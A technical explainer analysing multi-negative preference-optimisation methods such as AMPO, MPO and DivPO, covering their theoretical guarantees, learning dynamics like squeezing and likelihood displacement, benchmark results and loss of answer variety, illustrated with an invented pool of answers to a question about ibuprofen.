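Opt-Select rejects y2 because its exponential weights make y3 only twice as important to cover as y2. In terms of lost reward, y3 is eight times as important, since it scores 0.80 below y1 and y2 scores only 0.10 below. Opt-Select's cost gives a valid but loose bound. For the four negatives Opt-Select chooses, the bound is 0.99 × $L$, about three times the directly calculated value.

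The best set of four still rejects y9. If it didn't, y9 could have a probability of up to 0.9 × $L$, and the expected reward falls by 0.15 for every unit of probability that moves from y1 to y9. The calculation counts this only as a loss, although a question about their medicine would help some people more than a general explanation. Variety in itself doesn't raise the average reward, so a developer who wants to keep both kinds of good answer needs a different objective.

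### Guarantees for swapping and clustering

Opt-Select's search by single swaps can stop before it reaches the lowest-cost set. Theorem 6.2 of the AMPO paper guarantees that the final cost is at most five times the minimum. Arya, Garg and colleagues had already proved this for a standard clustering problem in *Local search heuristics for k-median and facility location problems*. They also showed that a search which can swap up to $p$ centres at once has a guarantee of $3 + 2/p$, so allowing two at a time lowers the factor from five to four. Gupta and Tangwongsan (2008) later simplified the analysis. (This is a different Gupta.)

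The AMPO paper's own proof of the factor of five has a gap. It assumes that the distance between two centres is no greater than the average distance from an answer to its centre in the best solution. This fails when the answers form two tight groups far apart, because that average is tiny while the centres are far from each other. The theorem still holds because it doesn't depend on this proof.

A factor of five is quite loose for a pool this small. The lowest cost in the ibuprofen example is 0.59, so a cost of 2.96 would still satisfy the guarantee. The search did reach the minimum, but even that selection leaves y2 and y9 among the negatives.

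Coreset's guarantee, Theorem 6.3, assumes that no two answers in a cluster are more than a distance $D$ apart. If the developer rejects one answer from each cluster, every other answer except the top one has a probability of at most $L \times D$. This bound follows directly from the Lipschitz constraint and holds whichever answer the developer rejects from each cluster, so it doesn't support Coreset's rule of rejecting the lowest-scored one.

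The limit can also be too loose to be useful. The useless answers span a distance of 0.3. With $L = 1$, the theorem would therefore allow a probability of up to 30% for each of the four answers that Coreset neither promotes nor rejects. These limits add up to 120%, so a policy could satisfy them without ever giving y1.

The rest of the theorem is that, with enough sampled data, the expected reward will come within a small factor of the best possible for most new pools of answers. If "best possible" means the highest reward a policy can reach, every set of negatives already achieves it. In the proof sketch, negatives are also chosen using many sampled pools and reused on a new pool, whereas Coreset clusters each prompt's answers separately. These difficulties are in addition to the one Gupta and colleagues concede, which is that real clusters may not be so tidy.

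### Does rejecting one answer lower its neighbours?

All these guarantees, including the worst-case bound, assume that rejecting an answer also limits similar answers. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how training on one text changes the probability of another. They split the effect of a single update into three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}\, \mathcal{K}\, \mathcal{G}$$

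Here $\eta$ is the training step size. $\mathcal{G}$ is the push that the loss gives to the model's scores for each possible next token in the training text. $\mathcal{K}$ describes how strongly that push carries over to the other text, which depends on how much the two texts rely on the same parameters. $\mathcal{A}$ converts the changes in scores into changes in log-probability. $\mathcal{K}$ is therefore the similarity that matters for training, but AMPO uses embedding distance instead.

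Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 preference pairs with models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The answers came from existing datasets, not from the models being trained. For 500 of the prompts, they had ChatGPT rephrase the preferred and rejected answers and tracked the probability of these rephrasings during training.

Rephrased versions of rejected answers became less probable, though more slowly than the rejected answers themselves. This partly supports AMPO's assumption. But rephrased versions of *preferred* answers also became less probable, though not as quickly, and so did almost everything else Ren and Sutherland tracked.

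Similarity in training also didn't follow meaning very closely. In a test with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, all the answers written by ChatGPT were very similar to one another in training, whatever they meant. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be because they share common phrases. If the same applies to the ibuprofen answers, the fluent but dangerous y7 may be closer to y1 in training than an embedding indicates, and rejecting y7 could make y1 less likely.

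As all these answers became less likely, the probability they lost went mainly to whatever output was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that when an update lowers the probability of one output, the most likely of the other outputs always gains. The remaining outputs tend to lose, especially if they are improbable. The effect is usually stronger when probability is already concentrated on a few outputs and when the rejected output was already unlikely.

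The earlier example with three possible tokens shows why the last condition matters. The tokens had probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and rejecting the third reduced the second to 18%, so rejecting something the model rarely writes can take probability from other uncommon outputs. If training instead rejects the 70% token with a step of the same size, the probabilities become 58%, 36% and 6%, because rejecting something the model often writes frees probability for the alternatives.

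To check this in a language model, Ren and Sutherland recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred answer. Over eight passes through the data, the average total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. These tokens don't necessarily make a good answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer treatment of the same framework, also connects squeezing to models that keep repeating phrases.

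AMPO should suffer less from squeezing at first, because its negatives come from the starting model and are answers that model is likely to write. But the experiments kept the same training answers throughout, so later updates push down negatives that earlier updates have already made less likely. Taking one negative from every cluster may make this worse, because an answer that is alone in its cluster in a pool of 32 probably belongs to a minority mode, and Coreset always uses it as a negative unless it is the top answer.

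Ren and Sutherland also tested a counterintuitive remedy: fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable when DPO lowers their probability. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the usual version, as judged by ChatGPT, which is expected after training on worse answers. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude.

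### When the preferred answer loses probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied *likelihood displacement*, their term for the preferred answer becoming less likely while the DPO loss falls. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, but they call it catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

They demonstrated the catastrophic kind by training models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" became more likely.

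This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It summarises the text so far in a vector $h$, and the score of token $z$ is the dot product of $h$ with that token's own vector, $W_z$. Preference training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{preferred}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels much of what they share, and the remaining direction may favour an unrelated token.

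Some invented vectors make this easier to see. The first coordinate roughly represents agreement and the second represents emphasis. Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves $(0.2, -0.7)$, and one training step that changes only $h$ has these effects:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1.0, 0.2) | −0.34 | 85% | 81% |
| Never | (−1.2, 0.9) | −0.87 | 5% | 3% |
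| Yes | (1.0, 0.0) | +0.20 | 10% | 16% |

The training has succeeded by the standard of the loss, since "No" now leads "Never" by a larger factor. But the model has also become more likely to give the opposite answer. (Real training changes the token vectors as well, which can strengthen or weaken the effect.)

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the vectors $h$ that the model computes at each position of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same for the rejected answer. The score is

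$$\mathrm{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A high score predicts that the preferred answer will lose probability. Razin and colleagues tested this by grouping UltraFeedback pairs by score, 512 to a group, and training on each group separately. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much probability their preferred answers lost. Preferred answers became much less probable in the highest-scoring groups and more probable in the lowest-scoring ones.

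Two simpler measures failed to predict the losses. The first counted the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the second compared only their final vectors $h$. Coreset and Opt-Select use another kind of similarity, computed by a separate encoder, so distances in their embeddings may be a poor guide to the effect of rejecting an answer.

In Razin and colleagues' most worrying experiment, safety training made two models less likely to refuse. Both models already refused most unsafe requests. Each wrote two answers to every request in a test collection and was then trained with DPO to prefer refusals. When both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the winner. Both were refusals in more than 70% of cases. Training reduced the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%.

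Displacement occurred even though the models had generated the answers themselves, so on-policy sampling isn't enough to prevent it. Removing pairs whose answers were too similar helped. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability also kept refusal rates from dropping, but they rose less.

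This evidence bears on AMPO's assumption that the top answer is exempt from the limits. Coreset and Opt-Select train the model to prefer y1 to y2, two careful answers that differ mainly in wording, like a pair of refusals. AMPO's loss, like DPO's, depends mainly on the ratios between the answers' strengths, so it doesn't stop y1 from losing probability. Razin and colleagues studied pairs, and the other three negatives here might offset the effect of y2. Still, rejecting an answer so close to the best one seems risky and of little benefit, and the worst-case bound also favours not rejecting it.

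### Can training keep its negatives and avoid the damage?

Some researchers have argued that preferred answers are bound to lose probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is never negative. For answers drawn from the reference model,

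$$\text{average of } \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own answers, but that average includes the rejected answers. If a model gives two answers half the time each and training changes this to 80% and 20%, the average log-probability falls by 0.22 while the preferred answer becomes more likely. The log-probability of the preferred answers has to fall only if they are typical of what the reference model writes, which may be roughly true when developers have just fine-tuned it on those answers. It isn't true in general, as Razin and colleagues' low-scoring groups show.

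*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already gives low probability. DPO reduces its push on pairs that the model separates well, but often not by enough, so these negatives still produce large and noisy updates. On this account, squeezing results from failing to control the push on rejected answers rather than from preference optimisation itself.

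*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to directions where the loss curves steeply, along which updates from rejected answers grow quickly. Its remedy is an established training method that discourages steep curvature, applied to the model's token scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* proposes simply weakening the updates from rejected answers.

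These remedies help with negatives that are improbable, but negatives can also do damage by resembling the correct answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in GRPO in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They show that when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, GRPO amounts to a weighted comparison between a group of correct answers and a group of incorrect ones, which makes it closely related to the set-against-set losses.

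Deng and colleagues had small models answer each mathematics question eight times and kept the questions that produced both right and wrong answers. They made one GRPO update for each question, always starting from the original model, and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. For many questions it rose very little, and for some it fell. When the update ignored the wrong answers, the gains were much larger. The questions with the smallest gains often had wrong answers that were nearly right, or that reached the right result in the wrong format.

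*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools and combines the two explanations. In its theorem, the harm to correct answers increases both when the wrong answers are improbable and when the model's internal vectors for correct and wrong answers are similar.

Dropping the negatives altogether isn't a good solution. Deng and colleagues found that it reduced average performance by 1.3% compared with ordinary GRPO. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training *only* on wrong answers, by making them less likely, improves reasoning and preserves the variety of solutions. Probability moves from the wrong answers to alternatives that were already fairly likely under the model. This doesn't necessarily conflict with squeezing, because on-policy training often penalises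 answers that the model is likely to give, as in the example where the 70% token lost probability and both alternatives gained.

That result may not hold widely. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated the comparison on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Training only on wrong answers matched but did not beat a standard method, DAPO, on the chance of finding a correct solution within 32 attempts. Training on only right or only wrong answers eventually damaged the model's reasoning, although the wrong answers were important for performance beyond the training questions.

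Deng and colleagues' own remedy keeps the wrong answers but reduces the penalty on the tokens where it most hinders the model from learning the correct answers. These tokens often belong to correct steps that right and wrong answers share. The method beat ordinary GRPO on mathematics tests with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Something similar could suit the ibuprofen question, where y7 may be almost identical to y1 except for a missing warning. Penalising all of y7 would discourage much sound advice, while a selective penalty could in principle fall mainly where the answer skips the warning. But finding that point may be harder in medical advice, where no program can check which parts of an answer are correct.

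## Do benchmark results favour covering more modes?

The mathematics gives no good reason to take a negative from every cluster, so the case for doing so depends on experiments. Gupta and colleagues tested AMPO on three benchmarks for chat models. Coreset, the selector that takes the lowest-scored answer in each cluster as a negative, did best on all three. BottomK takes the lowest-scored answers overall, regardless of meaning. Coreset's lead over BottomK is small enough that it could be partly due to chance, and it could have explanations other than greater variety.

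### The three benchmarks

All three benchmarks use a language model as the judge:

- AlpacaEval 2 takes its 805 questions from five datasets and compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, normally GPT-4 Turbo.
- Arena-Hard makes the same kind of comparison on 500 technical problems. *S-SPPO* (2026), which describes a related training method, notes that Arena-Hard separates models well and that its rankings correlate strongly with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models.
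- MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, with follow-up questions, and the judge marks each answer out of ten.

AlpacaEval 2 calculates its *length-controlled win rate* by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length between the two answers as one of the inputs, and then predicting the win rate with that difference set to zero. Suppose the judge would prefer a model's answers 50% of the time when they are the same length as the baseline's and 60% of the time when they are 100 words longer. If the model always writes 100 words more than the baseline, its raw win rate is 60% and its length-controlled win rate is 50%. The correction doesn't remove other errors, such as a judge overlooking the missing warning in y7.

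The benchmarks also score only one answer per question. A model that always gives y1 could do as well as one that sometimes gives y9, so the scores don't directly measure whether training has kept several good modes.

### AMPO's scores

Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already taught to follow instructions. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled 32 answers from it at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the draws slightly less random than the model's own probabilities. Skywork-Reward, a reward model of similar size, scored the answers. They report these results:

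| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4% | 28.4% | 26.9% | 7.93 |
| Best-versus-worst pair (SimPO) | 47.6% | 44.7% | 34.6% | 7.51 |
| BottomK | 50.8% | 50.5% | 35.3% | 8.11 |
| Coreset | 52.4% | 52.1% | 39.4% | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6% | 51.2% | 37.9% | 7.96 |

Coreset beats the best-versus-worst pair by 4.8 points on both Arena-Hard and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2. BottomK uses several negatives but no clustering, so its scores make it possible to divide that gain into two steps:

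| Benchmark | From one pair to BottomK | From BottomK to Coreset |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | +5.8 | +1.6 |
| Arena-Hard | +0.7 | +4.1 |
| MT-Bench | +0.60 | +0.01 |

On AlpacaEval 2, two thirds of the length-controlled gain comes from the first step. On Arena-Hard, most of the gain comes from clustering. On MT-Bench, clustering makes almost no difference.

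The first step both adds negatives and replaces SimPO's loss with AMPO's, so its gains can't be attributed to the extra negatives alone. The new loss may encourage longer answers, since the raw AlpacaEval win rate rises by 5.8 points and the length-controlled rate by only 3.2. The second step changes only the selector, and both AlpacaEval rates rise by 1.6 points, so there is no sign that clustering helped by making answers longer. The Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length.

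Opt-Select, the selector with the optimality theorem, trails k-means on every measure, by 0.8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 1.5 on Arena-Hard. These gaps are too small to prove that it is worse, but the scores give no evidence that a lower coverage cost produces a better model.

Gupta and colleagues make slightly different claims in two later abstracts. In the abstract of a workshop version, they describe the result as a 52% win rate over GPT-4o, which is probably a slip because AlpacaEval 2's standard baseline is the older GPT-4 Turbo. In the abstract of the ICML version, they also claim state-of-the-art results for Mistral 7B, a model from another developer, but give no scores for it. The scores in the table are for Llama only.

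### How much of the gain could be chance?

A benchmark's questions are a sample of what people might ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a single score is 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 on Arena-Hard. The difference between two independent scores has a larger standard error, about 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.1 on Arena-Hard. Clustering's gains of 1.6 and 4.1 points are 0.6 and 1.3 times these errors, so chance could explain both.

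This calculation is too pessimistic, though, because both models answer the same questions. Many questions are easy enough for both to beat the baseline or hard enough for both to lose, and these don't affect the difference between them. Only the questions on which the verdicts differ matter. If the verdicts differ on a share $s$ of the questions and one model leads by $\Delta$, the standard error of the lead is

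$$\sqrt{\frac{s-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

If the verdicts on Coreset and BottomK differed on 100 of Arena-Hard's 500 questions, Coreset's 4.1-point lead would mean that it won about 60 of those questions and BottomK about 40. The standard error would be 2.0 points, so the lead would be about two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference. If the same share of verdicts differed on AlpacaEval 2, the 1.6-point lead there would be only about one standard error. The real share could be higher or lower, and the published win rates aren't enough to work it out.

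Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs. Retraining the same model with different random choices, such as the order of the prompts, would give a slightly different model. In their results section, Gupta and colleagues give one score per method and don't mention repeated runs or error bars.

They also say that performance depends heavily on tuning. Raising a setting called $\gamma$ from 1 to 3 steadily improved the scores on AlpacaEval 2, so they may have used the benchmark to choose the settings as well as to measure the result. Choosing settings this way tends to inflate the final score slightly, and it affects a comparison if one method gets more tuning than another.

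Differences in evaluation can shift scores by as much as clustering does. Before any preference training, the same Llama model scores 22.3% on Arena-Hard in the MPO paper by Gupta and colleagues and 26.9% in the AMPO paper. This 4.6-point difference is larger than Coreset's lead over BottomK. Small differences between papers therefore mean very little, though scores within one table should be more comparable if they come from the same evaluation.

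### Variety or milder negatives?

Even if Coreset's lead is real, variety of meaning may not be the cause. In Gupta and colleagues' t-SNE plots, which show the answers' embeddings in two dimensions, the negatives chosen by Coreset and Opt-Select are more spread out than BottomK's. They conclude that the wider spread leads to better alignment. But both methods are designed to choose spread-out negatives, so the plots would look much the same whether or not the spread helped the model.

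Coreset's negatives also tend to score higher than BottomK's. In the ibuprofen example with four negatives, their average reward is 0.53, compared with 0.14 for BottomK's. Xiao and colleagues used no information about meaning, and found that replacing the lowest-scored of 400 answers with a somewhat better one raised the length-controlled win rate by seven points. The effect is probably smaller in a pool of 32, but it could account for some of a 1.6-point gain.

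To separate the two explanations, a developer could replace each of Coreset's negatives with another answer that has nearly the same score, chosen without regard to its embedding. If the model did just as well, the clusters wouldn't be responsible for its performance. A simpler control would reject $k$ answers at random. The AMPO table includes neither control.

Research on models that handle images comes closer to such a control. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared ways of choosing negative images while keeping the model and the form of the loss the same. A single artificially generated negative gave the weakest results. Three negatives chosen only for their similarity to the correct image did worse than a mixture of one generated image and two from the paper's own selector, which is designed to pick varied and informative negatives.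 Using the selector for all the negatives gave the best scores on every benchmark.

This is better evidence that the choice of negatives matters, because several of the alternatives also used three negatives. But variety isn't the selector's only criterion. Rejecting images also differs from rejecting written answers, because an image that doesn't match the text is plainly wrong, whereas Coreset may reject a good answer such as y9.

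*AudioLens* (2026) avoids that problem by relying on known correct answers. It trains a model to sort speech recordings into groups, using incorrect groupings as the rejected answers. It balances these across types of error, such as merging groups that should be separate or splitting one that should stay whole, so that the model doesn't learn about only a narrow class of mistakes. It also discards groupings that leave out a recording or that a program can't read, so the training concentrates on errors of judgement rather than format. A developer training a model to give medical advice could similarly balance the rejected answers across wrong doses, missing drug interactions and vague replies, but would have to identify these faults first.

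### More answers without clustering

The MPO experiments test whether training on more answers helps when they aren't grouped by meaning. Gupta and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores on AlpacaEval 2 rose consistently as the number of answers per prompt went from two to eight. They take this as evidence that suboptimal answers carry useful information.

The improvement could also come from a better best answer. If the developers sample more answers instead of using more of a fixed pool, the best one improves, which probably helped in Xiao and colleagues' experiments with larger pools. Eight answers also don't necessarily contain more modes than two, since several may be near-copies.

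Comparisons that give both methods the same number of answers or the same training time are more persuasive. MPO trains on four answers per prompt and DPO on two, so MPO uses as many answers with 25% of the prompts as DPO does with 50%. With the number of answers matched in this way, MPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on Mistral 7B. It also did better than DPO at every point when both had the same training time, although each of its steps takes longer. A developer who can train on only a fixed number of answers may therefore do better with more answers per prompt and fewer prompts.

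In another set of experiments, Gupta and colleagues used UltraFeedback's ready-made answers. One version of MPO had a single preferred answer and several rejected ones, as AMPO does:

| Method | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6% | 12.7% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| InfoNCA | 14.8% | 9.7% | 15.9% | 14.8% |
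| MPO, one preferred answer | 15.2% | 10.1% | 17.3% | 15.9% |
| MPO | 18.4% | 13.2% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| W-MPO | 20.3% | 12.8% | 20.1% | 18.5% |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled. The win rates are much lower than AMPO's mainly because these models started with far less training in following instructions.

When limited to one preferred answer, MPO scored below DPO in three of the four columns, so adding negatives doesn't always help. Ordinary MPO, which can also use several preferred answers, did better in every column. This is a reason to question whether AMPO should promote only the top answer, but the result may not apply to AMPO, which draws its negatives from the model itself.

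InfoNCA, which treated the ibuprofen answers best in the earlier table of gradients, scored below DPO throughout. The ibuprofen example may be unrepresentative, or the benchmarks may rarely test for the kind of fault it contains. MPO and W-MPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but almost the same on Arena-Hard.

W-MPO's results with answers generated by the model itself are the hardest to reconcile with the view that clustering matters. W-MPO gives extra weight to answers with extreme scores. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.1% and a raw win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 52.4% and 52.1% for Coreset. Yet W-MPO used only five answers per prompt, compared with Coreset's 32, and trained on the top two and bottom two by score, without using their meaning. Unweighted MPO scored lower than Coreset on AlpacaEval 2, at 49.0%, but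 nearly seven points higher on Arena-Hard, at 46.2%.

The two sets of experiments show that a model of this size can reach similar scores without clustering. They differ in their losses, sampling temperatures and evaluations, so we can't conclude that W-MPO is as good as Coreset or that MPO is better on technical questions. Drawing new answers from the updated model helped. After three rounds, each with different prompts and five new answers per prompt, MPO's length-controlled win rate was 53.75%.

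MPO's largest reported advantages probably overstate the effect of its loss. After one round, it led SPPO, an earlier method also trained in rounds, by 44.6% to 31.7%. Gupta and colleagues took SPPO's scores from its original paper. According to *S-SPPO*, SPPO judged answers with PairRM, a model of 0.4 billion parameters, whereas MPO used a reward model about 20 times as large. *S-SPPO* also copies SPPO's published scores, but it retrains two other methods, DPO and IPO, with the same procedure for generating answers, changing only the loss. A similar comparison for MPO would better show the effect of its loss.

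Later work on related ideas hasn't settled whether covering more modes improves benchmark results. *GAW-PO* reports an average gain of only 0.12 points from using four clusters, with the improvement most visible in question answering and mathematics. *DGPO* reports that its group loss improved accuracy by 1% to 3.6% on mathematics and science tests, but its method doesn't select solutions for variety. AMPO and MPO were developed on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may make different mistakes and leave less room for improvement.

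## What happens to good answers of an uncommon kind?

Researchers have to sample many answers to the same prompt, preferably before and after training, to find out whether a model has stopped giving good but uncommon answers such as y9, which starts with a question about which medicine the person takes.

### How much variety is lost?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 experiments by Kirk and others as evidence that reinforcement learning improves a model's answers but makes them less varied. More recent measurements mostly agree, but the size of the loss differs a lot. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 5.28 distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench before GRPO training and 2.08 after it. The 70-billion-parameter version started with less variety and fell from 2.95 to 2.31. When GX-Chen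 and colleagues trained a much smaller model with GRPO, the number fell only from 4.01 to 3.96.

In the best-known recent study, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each of 25 finished models to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 71% and 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

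These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request should be. Jiang and colleagues report similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between random pairs of answers, but note that this isn't a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of the similarity comes simply from answering the same prompt, and dispute that the time metaphors form two clusters. Some of the effect remains in their analysis, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Comparing finished models also doesn't show how much of the similarity was caused by preference training, and the before-and-after counts are better evidence for that.

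### Equal rewards and small gaps

Part of the explanation lies in the goal of the training. The formula for the best policy, used earlier to compare y1 with y9, gives these odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_9 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_9 \mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_9)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the model can give only two answers to the ibuprofen question. Before training, it gives the careful explanation (y1) 90% of the time and the question (y9) 10% of the time. The table shows how often it would ask the question after perfect training:

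| Reward of the question, compared with the explanation | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 higher | 15% | 94% |
| Equal | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05 lower | 6% | 0.07% |
| 0.15 lower | 2.4% | 1 in 29 million |

With equal rewards, the starting odds of 9 to 1 stay the same at any value of $\beta$, so changing the strength of the penalty can't make a rare answer more common. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at $\beta = 0.001$, which they call a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other if both start out equally likely.

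Some researchers had blamed the direction of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the penalty. The usual version averages over the trained policy's answers and is said to favour a single mode, while the other averages over the reference model's answers and is supposed to cover every mode. GX-Chen and colleagues show that either version can lead to one mode or several. The outcome depends more on the rewards, the starting probabilities and the strength of the penalty than on the direction of the divergence.

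In practice, training can narrow a model's range of answers further than this formula implies. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both, so its starting odds of giving each digit should not have changed. Yet in all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the digits, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. Chance probably contributed, because each training step uses a limited sample. If one digit happens to dominate a sample, it gets more reinforcement and is likely to dominate the next.

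An experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues also suggests a feedback loop. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, and trained it with DPO to prefer correctly formatted answers to badly formatted ones. Nothing in the pairs favoured one valid person over another. They measured variety as the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid answers. It averaged 20.4% when they drew the training answers once, at the start, and 8.5% when they drew new ones throughout training. (The untrained model scored 24.1%, but fewer than half of its answers were valid. That flatters its score, because repeats become more frequent as more answers count.)

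### Raters' liking for familiar text

The calculation takes the rewards as given, but human raters may themselves favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to psychological research in which people like what is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

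where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\epsilon$ is noise, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' liking for text that the original model finds probable. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\big(r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If $\alpha$ is above zero, equally useful answers no longer keep their starting odds. With $\alpha = \beta$, for example, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1.

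Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same rating for correctness, but raters still tended to find the more probable one more helpful. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Some of this preference may be justified, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity.

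The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. A fairer calculation starts from the reward. If the tokens of conventional answers are about 35% more probable than those of unusual ones, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 adds 0.17 to the reward for a conventional answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, that multiplies the odds of a conventional answer by about 5.5, provided the rewards use the same scale as the ratings. So the bias could be quite important without being the main cause of narrowing.

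Zhang, Yu and colleagues' remedy is to change the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one joke. They report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as with a direct request. This suggests that training had made the other answers unlikely without removing the model's ability to write them.

Stating probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with just asking for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 93% with the plain request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. The results were almost the same when both instructions were in the system prompt, the separate text that sets a model's general behaviour.

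### Choosing an uncommon answer as the winner

Diverse Preference Optimization, or DivPO, is Lanchantin and colleagues' method for making uncommon good answers more likely. It keeps the DPO loss and changes only which two answers form each training pair. A setting $\rho$ defines one band at the top of the reward range and another at the bottom. The winner is the most unusual answer in the top band, and the loser is the least unusual one in the bottom band. A developer can measure unusualness with the model's own probabilities, word frequency or a judge model.

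The ibuprofen rewards run from 0.10 to 0.90. With $\rho = 20\%$, the top band starts at 0.74 and contains y1, y2 and y9, while the bottom band contains the four useless answers. If distance in the embedding measures unusualness, DivPO trains the model to prefer y9 to y4 or y5. With four clusters, AMPO's Coreset selector makes y9 a negative, so training would lower y9's probability. DivPO avoids this because it first checks that an unusual answer is good.

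Which answer DivPO promotes depends heavily on the width of the band. At $\rho = 10\%$, only y1 can be the winner, so y9 is not promoted. At 50%, the top band includes y8, the fluent answer that omits the drug interaction. If the pool did not contain y9, y8 would be the most unusual answer in the band, and DivPO would promote it. DivPO is designed to preserve good modes, and even at the better setting it does little to suppress y7 and y8, because its loser is one of the useless answers.

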